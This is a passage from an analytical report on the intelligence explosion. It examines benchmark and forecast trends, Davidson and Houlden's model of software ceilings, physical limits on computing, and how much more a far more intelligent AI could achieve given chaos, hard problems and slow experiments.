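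But this only holds if both measures can go to infinity, and some can't. For example, a system's time horizon can become infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Suppose a system makes mistakes at a constant rate during a task and any mistake means failure. If it completes 97% of one-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is about 23 hours. At 98% the horizon is 34 hours, at 99% it is 69 hours, and at 100% it is infinite. If reliability rose steadily from 97% by one percentage point a month, it would reach its limit in the third month, but a graph of the time horizon would seem to show an explosion.

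Even then, the system would be perfect only at the kinds of task in the test. Ord warns that, likewise, unlimited effective compute might not give AI an advantage over people in every kind of intellectual work. A trend in effective compute could therefore continue for a long time while some abilities barely changed.

The choice of test also affects whether a speedup appears. Epoch AI estimates that growth in its index became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in time horizons became 40% faster that October. A third measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

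### The record of forecasts

A low benchmark score can be a poor guide to later performance. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

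General capability rose much less abruptly. Over the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 148 to 169, a gain of 21 points, compared with the 16 expected from the trend of 14 points a year. This rise, somewhat faster than usual, was enough to take the hardest tier from almost entirely unsolved to almost entirely solved. All its problems were too hard for models at the start, but their range of difficulty was too narrow for the tier to stay unsolved for long. The score on that tier can rise by only another 2.4 percentage points, so it can't show how much better at mathematics later models become.

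Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research have changed just as quickly. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, that predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its estimates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the update's contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the highest chance any of them gave of its arriving before 2029 was 50%. They also now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

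In April 2025, the same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which such AI arrives in 2027. By 2026 the group expected it later, but its forecast has since moved back near the original date. The main new evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That is a good reason to update, but the forecast now depends on the same uncertain question as METR's assessment of Anthropic. If most of the recent speedup turned out to be a one-off, much of the reason for the earlier dates would disappear.

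Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, and it had not slowed by November 2026. The experts and forecasters METR surveyed in 2025 also gave low odds to an acceleration that now looks well under way. But it would be a mistake to assume that every trend will therefore accelerate. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for almost three years, so a forecast that extended its 2022 rate of improvement would have been far too optimistic until 2026.

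### Beyond the range of the data

An intelligence explosion would take AI outside the conditions that produced all these trends. The data come from systems near or below human level at most of the tasks tested. People wrote the tests, supplied the completion times and usually knew the answers. Testing a system far above human level requires problems that people can't solve but whose solutions they can check. Such problems exist in mathematics and programming but are scarcer in fields where checking takes years.

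The models also learned largely from human work. Pretraining loss measures how well they predict existing text, and it can't fall below *E*, however capable the models become. A model close to that limit would predict what programmers write extraordinarily well, but its loss would be almost useless for telling it apart from a much more capable successor.

Nearly all the data come from one approach to AI research, in which companies pretrain Transformers on large amounts of text and then train them further. Even within this approach, the sources of progress can be surprising. Patel and Han (2026) found in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that better data made training their small models 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Extrapolating both gains assumes that companies will keep finding better data or better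 ways to generate it. The combined gain of about 44-fold is less than a doubling each year, while estimates for larger models are usually around a tripling. A trend measured at one scale can be quite wrong at another, and these tests used far less compute than a leading model does. Unpublished methods may also be better than the ones tested.

The most direct problem with extrapolating current trends to a software-driven explosion is that they depend partly on growth in computing power. If 4.5 points on the Epoch index correspond to a doubling of effective compute, the current rise of 14 points a year corresponds to slightly more than three doublings. A yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency accounts for about half of that. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the index would rise by only about 7 points a year, unless AI's help with research made up the difference.

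Even the software half may depend on growing compute, because many new methods, such as the Transformer, help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* in which a new method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times the compute. Researchers who compare the methods only at the larger scale would count a fourfold software gain, though much of it came from the extra compute.

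Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. A company that adopted the method when its runs were small counted a gain of 1.1 at the time. In later comparisons, both the old and the new models use the method, so its growing benefit cancels out. Davidson calls on companies to publish the data that would show whether his guess is right. The problem remains for the long historical trends that outsiders use.

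Suppose an intelligence explosion raised effective compute a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. If the best score on the Epoch index kept rising by 4.5 points per doubling, it would go from 174 to about 219. No existing benchmark could confirm such a score, and nobody knows which abilities would come with it.

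## How much improvement is possible before limits stop it?

Nobody knows how far AI could improve before something stopped it. For software alone, estimates range from about a tenfold gain in efficiency to a ten-quadrillion-fold gain. Trends in current systems are a poor guide to the height of an explosion, so some researchers have tried to work back from the limits instead. The most detailed attempt is Davidson and Houlden's model, which Forethought published in August 2025. Physics sets limits, but they are so distant that other obstacles would probably stop progress first, and those are much harder to estimate.

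### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six limits that could stop AI from improving, starting with the most fundamental:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, could lose a game in which its opponent started with a big enough advantage, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- Resources are limited. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. A mind that used the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but reaching the other stars would take a very long time.
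- The best possible silicon chip may do far less computing with the same resources than physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of program on the same chips.
- Training data may lack what AI needs to learn certain skills, especially knowledge that depends on context or that people can't put into words.
- The AI that begins the process may have defects that halt progress before any of the other limits matter.

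An explosion would end at the first ceiling it reached, unless AI found a way past it. If that ceiling were a lack of suitable training data, the resulting system might be far better than any person at mathematics and still be poor at running a factory. Ord points out that people often assume instead that an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, and then describe the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

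For the same reason, two intelligence explosions could end at different levels. Two companies might have the same number of chips but different data. One might have only text, code and problems with checkable answers, while the other also has years of recordings from laboratories and factories. A lack of data could then stop the first company's AI at a level that the second company's AI passes easily.

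The AI systems that begin the process could differ even with the same chips and data. One that judged new designs only by quick tests would keep rejecting designs that perform well only after long training. It could get stuck with a design that a better starting system would have abandoned.

Progress can also stop far short of perfection. Ord suggests that a system might strain under its own growing size or complexity. In a very large program, for example, every change has to work with thousands of earlier ones, and eventually most of the effort may go into keeping the program working.

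Individual algorithms have limits too. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code whose efficiency can at most double. They also note that if there were a hard limit on what models can do, algorithmic efficiency could improve faster and faster without making AI more capable, and would only reduce the compute needed for the same ability.

### What physics allows

The best-known physical bound on computing is Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

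Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this into a limit for AI chips. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. At ten erasures per operation, a chip could do about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 could do about 10¹³, so in principle their energy efficiency could improve three-million-fold.

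Today's kind of chip would stop improving much earlier. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to send signals along the wires between them. Their median estimate was that such chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

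Davidson and Houlden use an estimate of 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime of learning, which is about 10¹⁵ operations per second over 30 years. The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), so it does roughly 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

| | Operations per joule | Possible gain before Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip, 16-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10¹² | 20-million-fold |
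| AI chips in 2025, Forethought's round figure | 10¹³ | 3-million-fold |
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ | 600,000-fold |
| Best chip of today's kind, 16-bit numbers | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 100,000-fold |
| Landauer's limit, 8-bit numbers | 3 × 10¹⁹ | none |

The gains in the two 16-bit rows are somewhat too high, because longer numbers require more erasures. The brain's row is the least certain, because nobody has a good way to count the brain's operations. In that row, the brain is five times as efficient as a 2025 chip, but *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that it is 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as AI chips in sustained use.

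Other physical bounds are higher still. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) uses a speed limit under which a system with energy *E* can do at most 2*Et*/πħ operations in time *t*, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass in one kilogram of matter counted as energy, the bound would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The brain, which weighs a little more than a kilogram, does perhaps 10¹⁵.

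Such bounds are true but of little use for predicting where progress would stop. Airliners fly at about a millionth of the speed of light, the physical limit, yet their cruising speed has hardly changed since the 1960s. Fuel costs and noise became constraints at speeds far below that limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* describes limits on the scale of Landauer's as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

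Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. Reversible computing, which keeps enough information to undo every step, could in principle use less energy than the limit.

A bigger problem is that these bounds apply to single operations, and physics doesn't determine how many operations a thought requires. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy efficiency of AI hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times below the thermodynamic limit, a far larger gap than Forethought's three million. Single logic gates use only 10³ to 10⁶ times the minimum energy. The rest of the gap arises because a model does about a trillion operations for each token, and each operation erases many bits. An algorithm that needed a thousandth as many operations would shrink the gap by three orders of magnitude on the same chips.

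The height of a software-driven explosion depends on how good the algorithms can get. A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. So there is a ceiling, but this argument doesn't show how high it is.

### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden compare AI with human learning instead of with the laws of physics. Their model starts at full automation, when 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at a company. Each system is as able as the person and thinks 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The model has three main parameters:

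- The initial speedup is how much faster software progress becomes at full automation. They use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, *r*, determine whether progress then accelerates. They use 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the ceiling is how much more efficient software can become. They use 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with all values in between equally likely.

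The estimate of the initial speedup is based mostly on people's guesses. In a survey of five AI researchers, answers about the total effect implied that software progress would become 10 times as fast, while answers about each source of speedup separately implied 28 times as fast. A simple economic model gives a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems may have found the easier improvements by then.

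For *r*, they began with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They then lowered it to 3 because the company could not keep adding computing power for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that need ever more chips. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because software will be closer to its ceiling by 2030.

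Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a few methods that help large models more than small ones. If so, the fourth adjustment may be too small.

The fifth adjustment depends on the height of the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. With a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, *r* drops from 1.7 to about 1.2 over the next three orders of magnitude. With a ceiling twenty orders of magnitude away, it would drop only to about 1.4. A higher ceiling therefore also makes acceleration more likely.

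### How they got 6 to 16 orders of magnitude

The first of the two parts of the distance estimate is the gap between AI and human learning efficiency. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10²⁸ operations to train, compared with 10²⁴ for a human, which makes it 10,000 times less efficient. Both figures are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to six orders of magnitude for the gap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly estimates that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people.

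The second part is how far learning could improve beyond the human level. Davidson and Houlden list seven sources of improvement and guess the size of each:

| Why human learning is not the limit | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| People get too little data for the size of their brains | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Little of what people learn is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| The quality of the data could be much better | 3 to 300 times |
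| Brains have physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation would raise ability | 3 to 10 times |
| Evolution may have missed better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| AI systems could share information faster than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the clearest reasoning. According to a scaling law for language models, a network should learn from about 20 pieces of data for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections that play a similar role, so it should get about 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. At one piece per second, it gets only about 10⁹ in 30 years. If the law applies to brains, and Davidson and Houlden warn that it may not, a smaller network with more data could match the brain's performance with around 30,000 times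 less computing.

Multiplying the low ends of the seven rows gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and that some gains might overlap, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first part gives a total of 6 to 16.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress. The model's ceiling is then 6 to 16 years of progress away. By sampling from the ranges many times, they got these probabilities:

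| Progress, at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than three years | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than ten years | about 20% | about 10% |

In one version of the model, part of each software gain goes into shorter training runs, and the results hardly change. Another version, in which AI takes over research gradually, starts earlier, when software is further from its limits. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises to 32%.

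### Is the range too narrow?

Critics objected that the model is much more precise than the evidence behind it. One of them asked why better learning algorithms should bring a 3- to 30-fold improvement instead of a 300-fold or three-million-fold one, since the known laws of physics hardly restrict the answer. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people about possible improvements and asked them to guess how large each would be. He agreed that the estimates of the ceiling were especially speculative and that the real uncertainty was much wider than the model's range.

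He then raised the upper end of the gains beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of more than ten years rose by about ten percentage points. The forecast of a moderately large explosion is therefore fairly robust to a higher ceiling, but the forecast of an extreme one depends on a guess about how high the ceiling is.

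The range could also be too high. According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Past progress gives their view some support. Epoch AI has found a hundredfold gain in training efficiency over three years for GPT-2's level of performance, but no clear example of a much larger gain.

That record is an imperfect test, because it measures how little computing developers need to reproduce an old ability. Davidson and Houlden's range describes how much more ability they could get from the same amount of computing, and there may be more room for that kind of improvement. No program will ever make a pocket calculator match a top human expert, but we can't infer from this what the best program for a modern data centre could do.

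Much larger gains have happened in hardware. Ho and colleagues report that computers now do about a quadrillion times as many computations per unit of energy as ENIAC, an early electronic computer, did in 1946. That gain of 15 orders of magnitude is near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, but it took almost eighty years and several changes of technology, including the switch from vacuum tubes to transistors.

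### Ceilings at 3, 6 and 16 orders of magnitude

To see how much the ceiling matters, we can run the model's equations with different ceilings. The table shows how many orders of magnitude software improves by in the first year after full automation. It uses the model's median values, which are an initial speedup of 8 and progress about 1.2 times as fast when research labour doubles.

| Distance to the ceiling | Gain in the first year, *r* = 1.2 | Gain in the first year, *r* = 2.4 |
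|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 5.2 | 14.7 |

If *r* starts at 1.2, raising the ceiling from 3 to 16 orders of magnitude only about doubles the gain in the first year. Most of that gain comes from the initial speedup, and there is little acceleration. *r* falls as software improves, and it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. With a ceiling at 11 orders of magnitude, progress starts slowing after less than two orders of magnitude of improvement.

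If *r* starts at 2.4, the amount of progress depends heavily on the ceiling. With only three orders of magnitude of improvement available, AI reaches the ceiling in less than six months, after about one GPT-sized jump. With 16 available, it gains almost 15 in the first year. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of ten years of progress in one year at only about 20% because progress that fast requires both a strong feedback loop and a high ceiling.

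These numbers assume that *r* falls steadily until the ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden admit could easily be very wrong. Returns might collapse much earlier, for example if further improvements required huge experiments. Or they might hold steady until the last order of magnitude before the ceiling, in which case even an explosion that began with an *r* of 1.2 would keep accelerating most of the way.

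### Better chips and more chips

If software stopped improving, AI could still gain from hardware. Forethought estimated the room for each kind of improvement, using 12 orders of magnitude for software, about the middle of a range that it calculated in much the same way:

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 18 |
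| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | 9 | 32 |

Only about two of the six orders of magnitude for better chips (Ho and colleagues' factor of 200) are available with today's technology. The other four would require a new kind of chip. Designing chips for a single task can already bring large gains. The review *limits to computation* mentions a 500-fold improvement in the efficiency of video decoding, but warns that such chips often cannot adapt to new algorithms. That would be a serious drawback if AI were changing its own algorithms every few weeks.

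The estimate for more chips is based on energy. In early 2025, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a gain of a little over five orders of magnitude. Solar collectors in space could in principle capture another billion times as much.

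These gains would arrive much more slowly than gains from better software. A factor of 300,000 is about 18 doublings, which would take 18 years if the stock of chips doubled every 12 months, roughly the pace Davidson and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's sales. AI and robots might shorten the doubling time. Growth beyond the solar system would be slower still. Ord notes that it would be cubic, because spacecraft travelling outwards at a constant speed reach a volume of space that grows with the cube of time. After 1,000 years of such expansion, the resources within reach would be growing by only 0.3% a year.

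The totals are upper limits for an economy with no wars, regulation or shortages of materials, so they are not forecasts. They do show that AI could keep improving even if software progress reached a low limit. In Davidson and colleagues' scenario of a software explosion that soon stops, better and more numerous chips later bring much more AI progress.

Hardware can also delay progress, because a company might develop better software before it has enough compute to run it. Burtsev gives an example in which ASI requires 100 times as much effective compute as AGI, the lower of his two levels. Without any hardware limit, his AI system takes about 12 years to get from AGI to ASI. If the company reaches AGI with only twice the effective compute AGI needs, and the supply grows by 25% a year with continuous compounding, it takes about 16 years.

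### A loop that runs out of room

A feedback loop can pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Burtsev calls the room for improvement that makes this possible a "recursive runway". In his model, research gets harder at the rate:

*σ = β ÷ (X − x)*

Here *x* is capability, *X* is the ceiling and *β* sets how quickly research gets harder. If *β* is 2 and *X* is 1, the rate is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the ceiling and 20 at 90% of the way, and it grows without limit as AI approaches the ceiling. However strong the feedback is, the growing difficulty eventually outweighs it, and the reproduction number falls below 1.

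Burtsev compares several strengths of feedback with the same ceiling. He places AGI halfway to the ceiling and ASI at 80% of the way.

| Potential gain from feedback, *a* | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI | Where the loop falls below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 | never above it |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 | never above it |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 30% of the way to the ceiling |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 67% of the way |
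| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 87% of the way |

The years are only illustrations, although Burtsev chose the pace without feedback to match expert surveys. In the third row, the simulation described earlier, the loop drops below the threshold long before AGI. AI still reaches AGI 11 years sooner than without feedback, because it keeps the capability it gained. In the last row, AI reaches both AGI and ASI while the loop is above the threshold, and the step between them takes less than six months. All five cases have the same ceiling, so in this model stronger feedback speeds up an explosion without raising its limit.

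A new paradigm, such as a replacement for neural networks, could raise the ceiling. In the third row, the reproduction number has fallen to about 0.75 by the time AI is halfway to the ceiling. If a discovery then raised the ceiling by half, the remaining distance would double and the reproduction number would rise to about 1.5. A second explosion could begin at once, before AI had become any more capable.

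Burtsev concludes that AI could go through several such episodes, each ending when a paradigm is exhausted. The pauses between them could be short if AI is good at finding new paradigms, or last for decades if it is only good at refining the current one. Davidson and Houlden's model leaves out the chance that AI will discover a radically better approach and the chance that today's approach will stop improving soon after full automation, so they think it understates the probability of both very large and very small explosions.

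## What could a far more intelligent system do?

Even if we knew exactly how much more efficient AI's algorithms would become, we would not know what the resulting systems could do. Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude describes only how far software might improve. A company whose algorithms became a thousand times as efficient could run many more copies of the same AI, make each copy think faster, or train a better one. All of these might help in mathematics, but none would help at tic-tac-toe, because most children already know how to force a draw.

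So the height of an explosion depends partly on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a system can achieve by thinking better.

### More copies, faster thinking and better thinking

Suppose a company can run either a thousand copies of an AI researcher or one copy that thinks a thousand times as fast. Both do the same amount of thinking per day. The copies can examine a thousand separate ideas at once. But if a problem takes a thousand steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes a day at normal speed, the copies still need a thousand days, while the fast researcher needs one.

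Computers are very good at long chains of steps. Yudkowsky estimates that a human conversation running without a break for 150,000 years, with one statement every five seconds, would contain about 10¹² statements. An ordinary processor from 2013 carries out about 10¹⁴ operations in sequence each day, although each operation is much simpler than a statement.

A human-level AI could seem like a genius just by thinking fast. Hall calculates that one running a thousand times as fast as a person could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

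But greater speed or numbers don't necessarily produce better thinking. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that merely runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. A dog that can't understand what an equation is won't solve one with more time, and neither will a million such dogs.

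Running many copies of an AI can sometimes make up for a lack of ability. If an AI has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a success. If the chance is one in a billion, a thousand attempts raise the chance of a success to only about one in a million. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, so extra copies help most when answers are easy to check.

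In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. According to Yudkowsky, the team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which he says weakens the evidence substantially. AI systems could also cooperate better than the voters did, because they could copy a skill from one system to all the others.

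### The case from brains and evolution

Yudkowsky begins his case for large returns to better thinking by comparing humans with chimpanzees, our closest relatives. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, with much the same anatomy. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees are an endangered species. Hall put their number at about 100,000 in 2007, roughly the number of human babies born every eight hours. If a fairly small change in brains made this much difference, an improvement beyond the human level might make a similar difference.

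Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap in intelligence between humans and other apes to better algorithms in the brain. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. Human evolution is also evidence against the idea that each step in intelligence requires ten times as much hardware, because three such steps would have required a brain a thousand times as large.

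The human brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor keeping the brain smaller and using the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, a better AI algorithm could make additional chips more valuable, and more chips could make it more worthwhile to improve the algorithm.

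He also sees no sign that improvements became harder to find. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that these named fossils are arbitrary markers, but population genetics gives him a more precise argument. If a mutation gives its carriers a fraction *s* more offspring than average, in a population of *N*:

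*chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s*

*generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N) ÷ s*

In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading through the population, which takes about 1,800 generations. With a 0.01% advantage, the chance is 0.02% and the spread takes about 184,000 generations, a large part of the few hundred thousand since our ancestors and those of chimpanzees separated. If each improvement to the brain had brought a smaller advantage than the last, the brain's evolution would have almost stopped.

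### What the human record leaves open

This evidence has weaknesses, and Yudkowsky points out many of them himself. The fourfold growth in brain size doesn't show how much a larger brain would add with the same algorithms. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so human heads had probably not reached the largest size that childbirth allows, and the pressure for larger brains seems to have faded. John von Neumann's exceptional intelligence did not require a brain even twice the average size. Among living people, brain size correlates only weakly with IQ (about 0.3), and childhood nutrition could explain part of that correlation.

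The steady pace of evolution is ambiguous too. As our ancestors came to rely more on intelligence, it probably decided more of the competition between them. This stronger selection could have kept brains improving at the same pace even if each improvement was harder to find.

The genetic argument is about how many offspring people have, not what they are able to do. A mutation can spread because it makes people slightly better at outwitting their rivals, even if it doesn't let them solve any new kind of problem. So greater intelligence could bring high returns in evolution without doing the same in science.

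The most important objection is that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from a one-time gain. Humans can talk and write, so knowledge builds up across billions of people and many generations. No single brain could have invented nuclear power from scratch. This objection is close to Chollet's view that most human ability comes from civilisation. If the gain came from learning to accumulate knowledge, a better brain would not bring another gain of the same size.

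Yudkowsky replies that the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, so humans didn't get the full benefit of sharing knowledge at the first step. People still share it badly. A physicist can't copy her understanding into a student's head, whereas AI systems could copy complete skills. He suspects humans are closer to 1% than 99% of the way past this threshold, but concedes that the first 1% might have brought most of the benefit.

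A similar objection, found in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, is that any mind that reaches human level can think about anything thinkable, so it can improve only by getting faster. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing, because many people try and fail to understand linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

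The human record is therefore good evidence that intelligence doesn't always require exponentially more hardware, but much weaker evidence about intelligence above human level, because it contains no examples of it.

### Chaos and prediction

Performance on some tasks has a low ceiling because doing better would require predictions that no amount of intelligence could make. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this argument on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so even much better measurements extend a forecast only a little.

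Pinball is a simple example. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. If a player knows the position to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error becomes as large as a disk after three or four bounces. If the player knows it to within the width of an atom, a million times as precisely, the error takes about 12 bounces to grow that large. No one can measure the position more precisely than that, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict the ball's path much beyond 12 bounces.

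The limit of weather prediction also seems close to what people can already do. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, a detailed forecast is worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Since Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, the conventional limit has been about two weeks. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) points out that this figure is an average, and some forecasts fail much sooner.

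The true limit may be higher. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts for past weather. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for at least 33 days. This shows that such starting conditions exist, but the adjustments relied on knowing how the weather had turned out, so a forecaster might not be able to find those conditions in time. The weather model might also be more predictable than the real atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) discusses whether missing the butterfly effect, the growth of tiny disturbances into large ones, is a feature or a bug of accurate AI weather models. Even a limit of 33 days would be only about three times the current useful range.

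Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. A good pinball player can aim for shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the table. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day. So a superintelligence could not foresee all the long-term consequences of a single remark, but it could still pursue a goal by watching what happened and adjusting in response.

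Chaos may also make people partly unpredictable. According to AI Impacts, chaos among neurons can make an exact simulation of a brain diverge from the original in less than a second. If so, an AI couldn't find the perfect argument by testing arguments on a simulated copy of its listener. It could still use general knowledge of how people behave, as a good salesperson does, and nobody knows how far it could surpass people at this.

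The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals. In Swedish data, doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work has a longer horizon. Barak and Edelman conclude that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence helps less when the future is chaotic, but doubts the conclusion, because people are also bad at many things that are predictable in principle. Chief executives may instead need other qualities more, such as charisma.

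### Hard problems and solved games

Other problems are predictable but take so much computing that even huge improvements barely help. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, each additional choice doubles the work. A computer that can handle 50 choices can therefore handle only 60 after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, though both are far more than a person could handle by hand.

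In what Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", improving AI is itself a problem of this kind. Suppose each doubling of the work put into research adds one unit of gain. A million units of work then produce a gain of about 20. If AI adds those 20 units to the next round of research, the gain rises by only 0.00003, so the feedback loop stops almost immediately.

Yudkowsky rejects this picture, partly because human evolution doesn't fit it. Intelligence can also make most of a search unnecessary. Kasparov competed with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue while considering only about two moves a second, far fewer than the machine did, because he could tell which moves deserved attention. Exhaustive search sets a firm limit only if a problem has no pattern to exploit, and a more intelligent system might find patterns that people have missed.

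In games, the ceiling is perfect play. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. In chess, the ceiling is well above human level, and computers have been better than the best people since 1997. The best programs now draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so an even stronger program could do little better. Chess players can't invent new pieces, but in most of life people can create new options, as when a company responds to a strong competitor by inventing a new product.

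### Knowledge that takes time to gather

Scientists also need observations, and some of these arrive slowly. Yudkowsky remarks that doubling the thinking speed of astronomers would make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Particle physicists similarly depend on accelerators that take years to build. Faster thinking stops helping close to the human level in these fields, but far above it in pure mathematics, which needs almost no observations.

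Many fields are limited partly by thinking and partly by experiments. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their work is limited more by people's time than by equipment. Faster thinking would speed up such work until experiments became the main delay. A system that also thought better could go further by choosing more informative experiments or learning more from existing data. If slow instruments were holding it back, a very capable system would also work on faster ones, though it would still have to build them.

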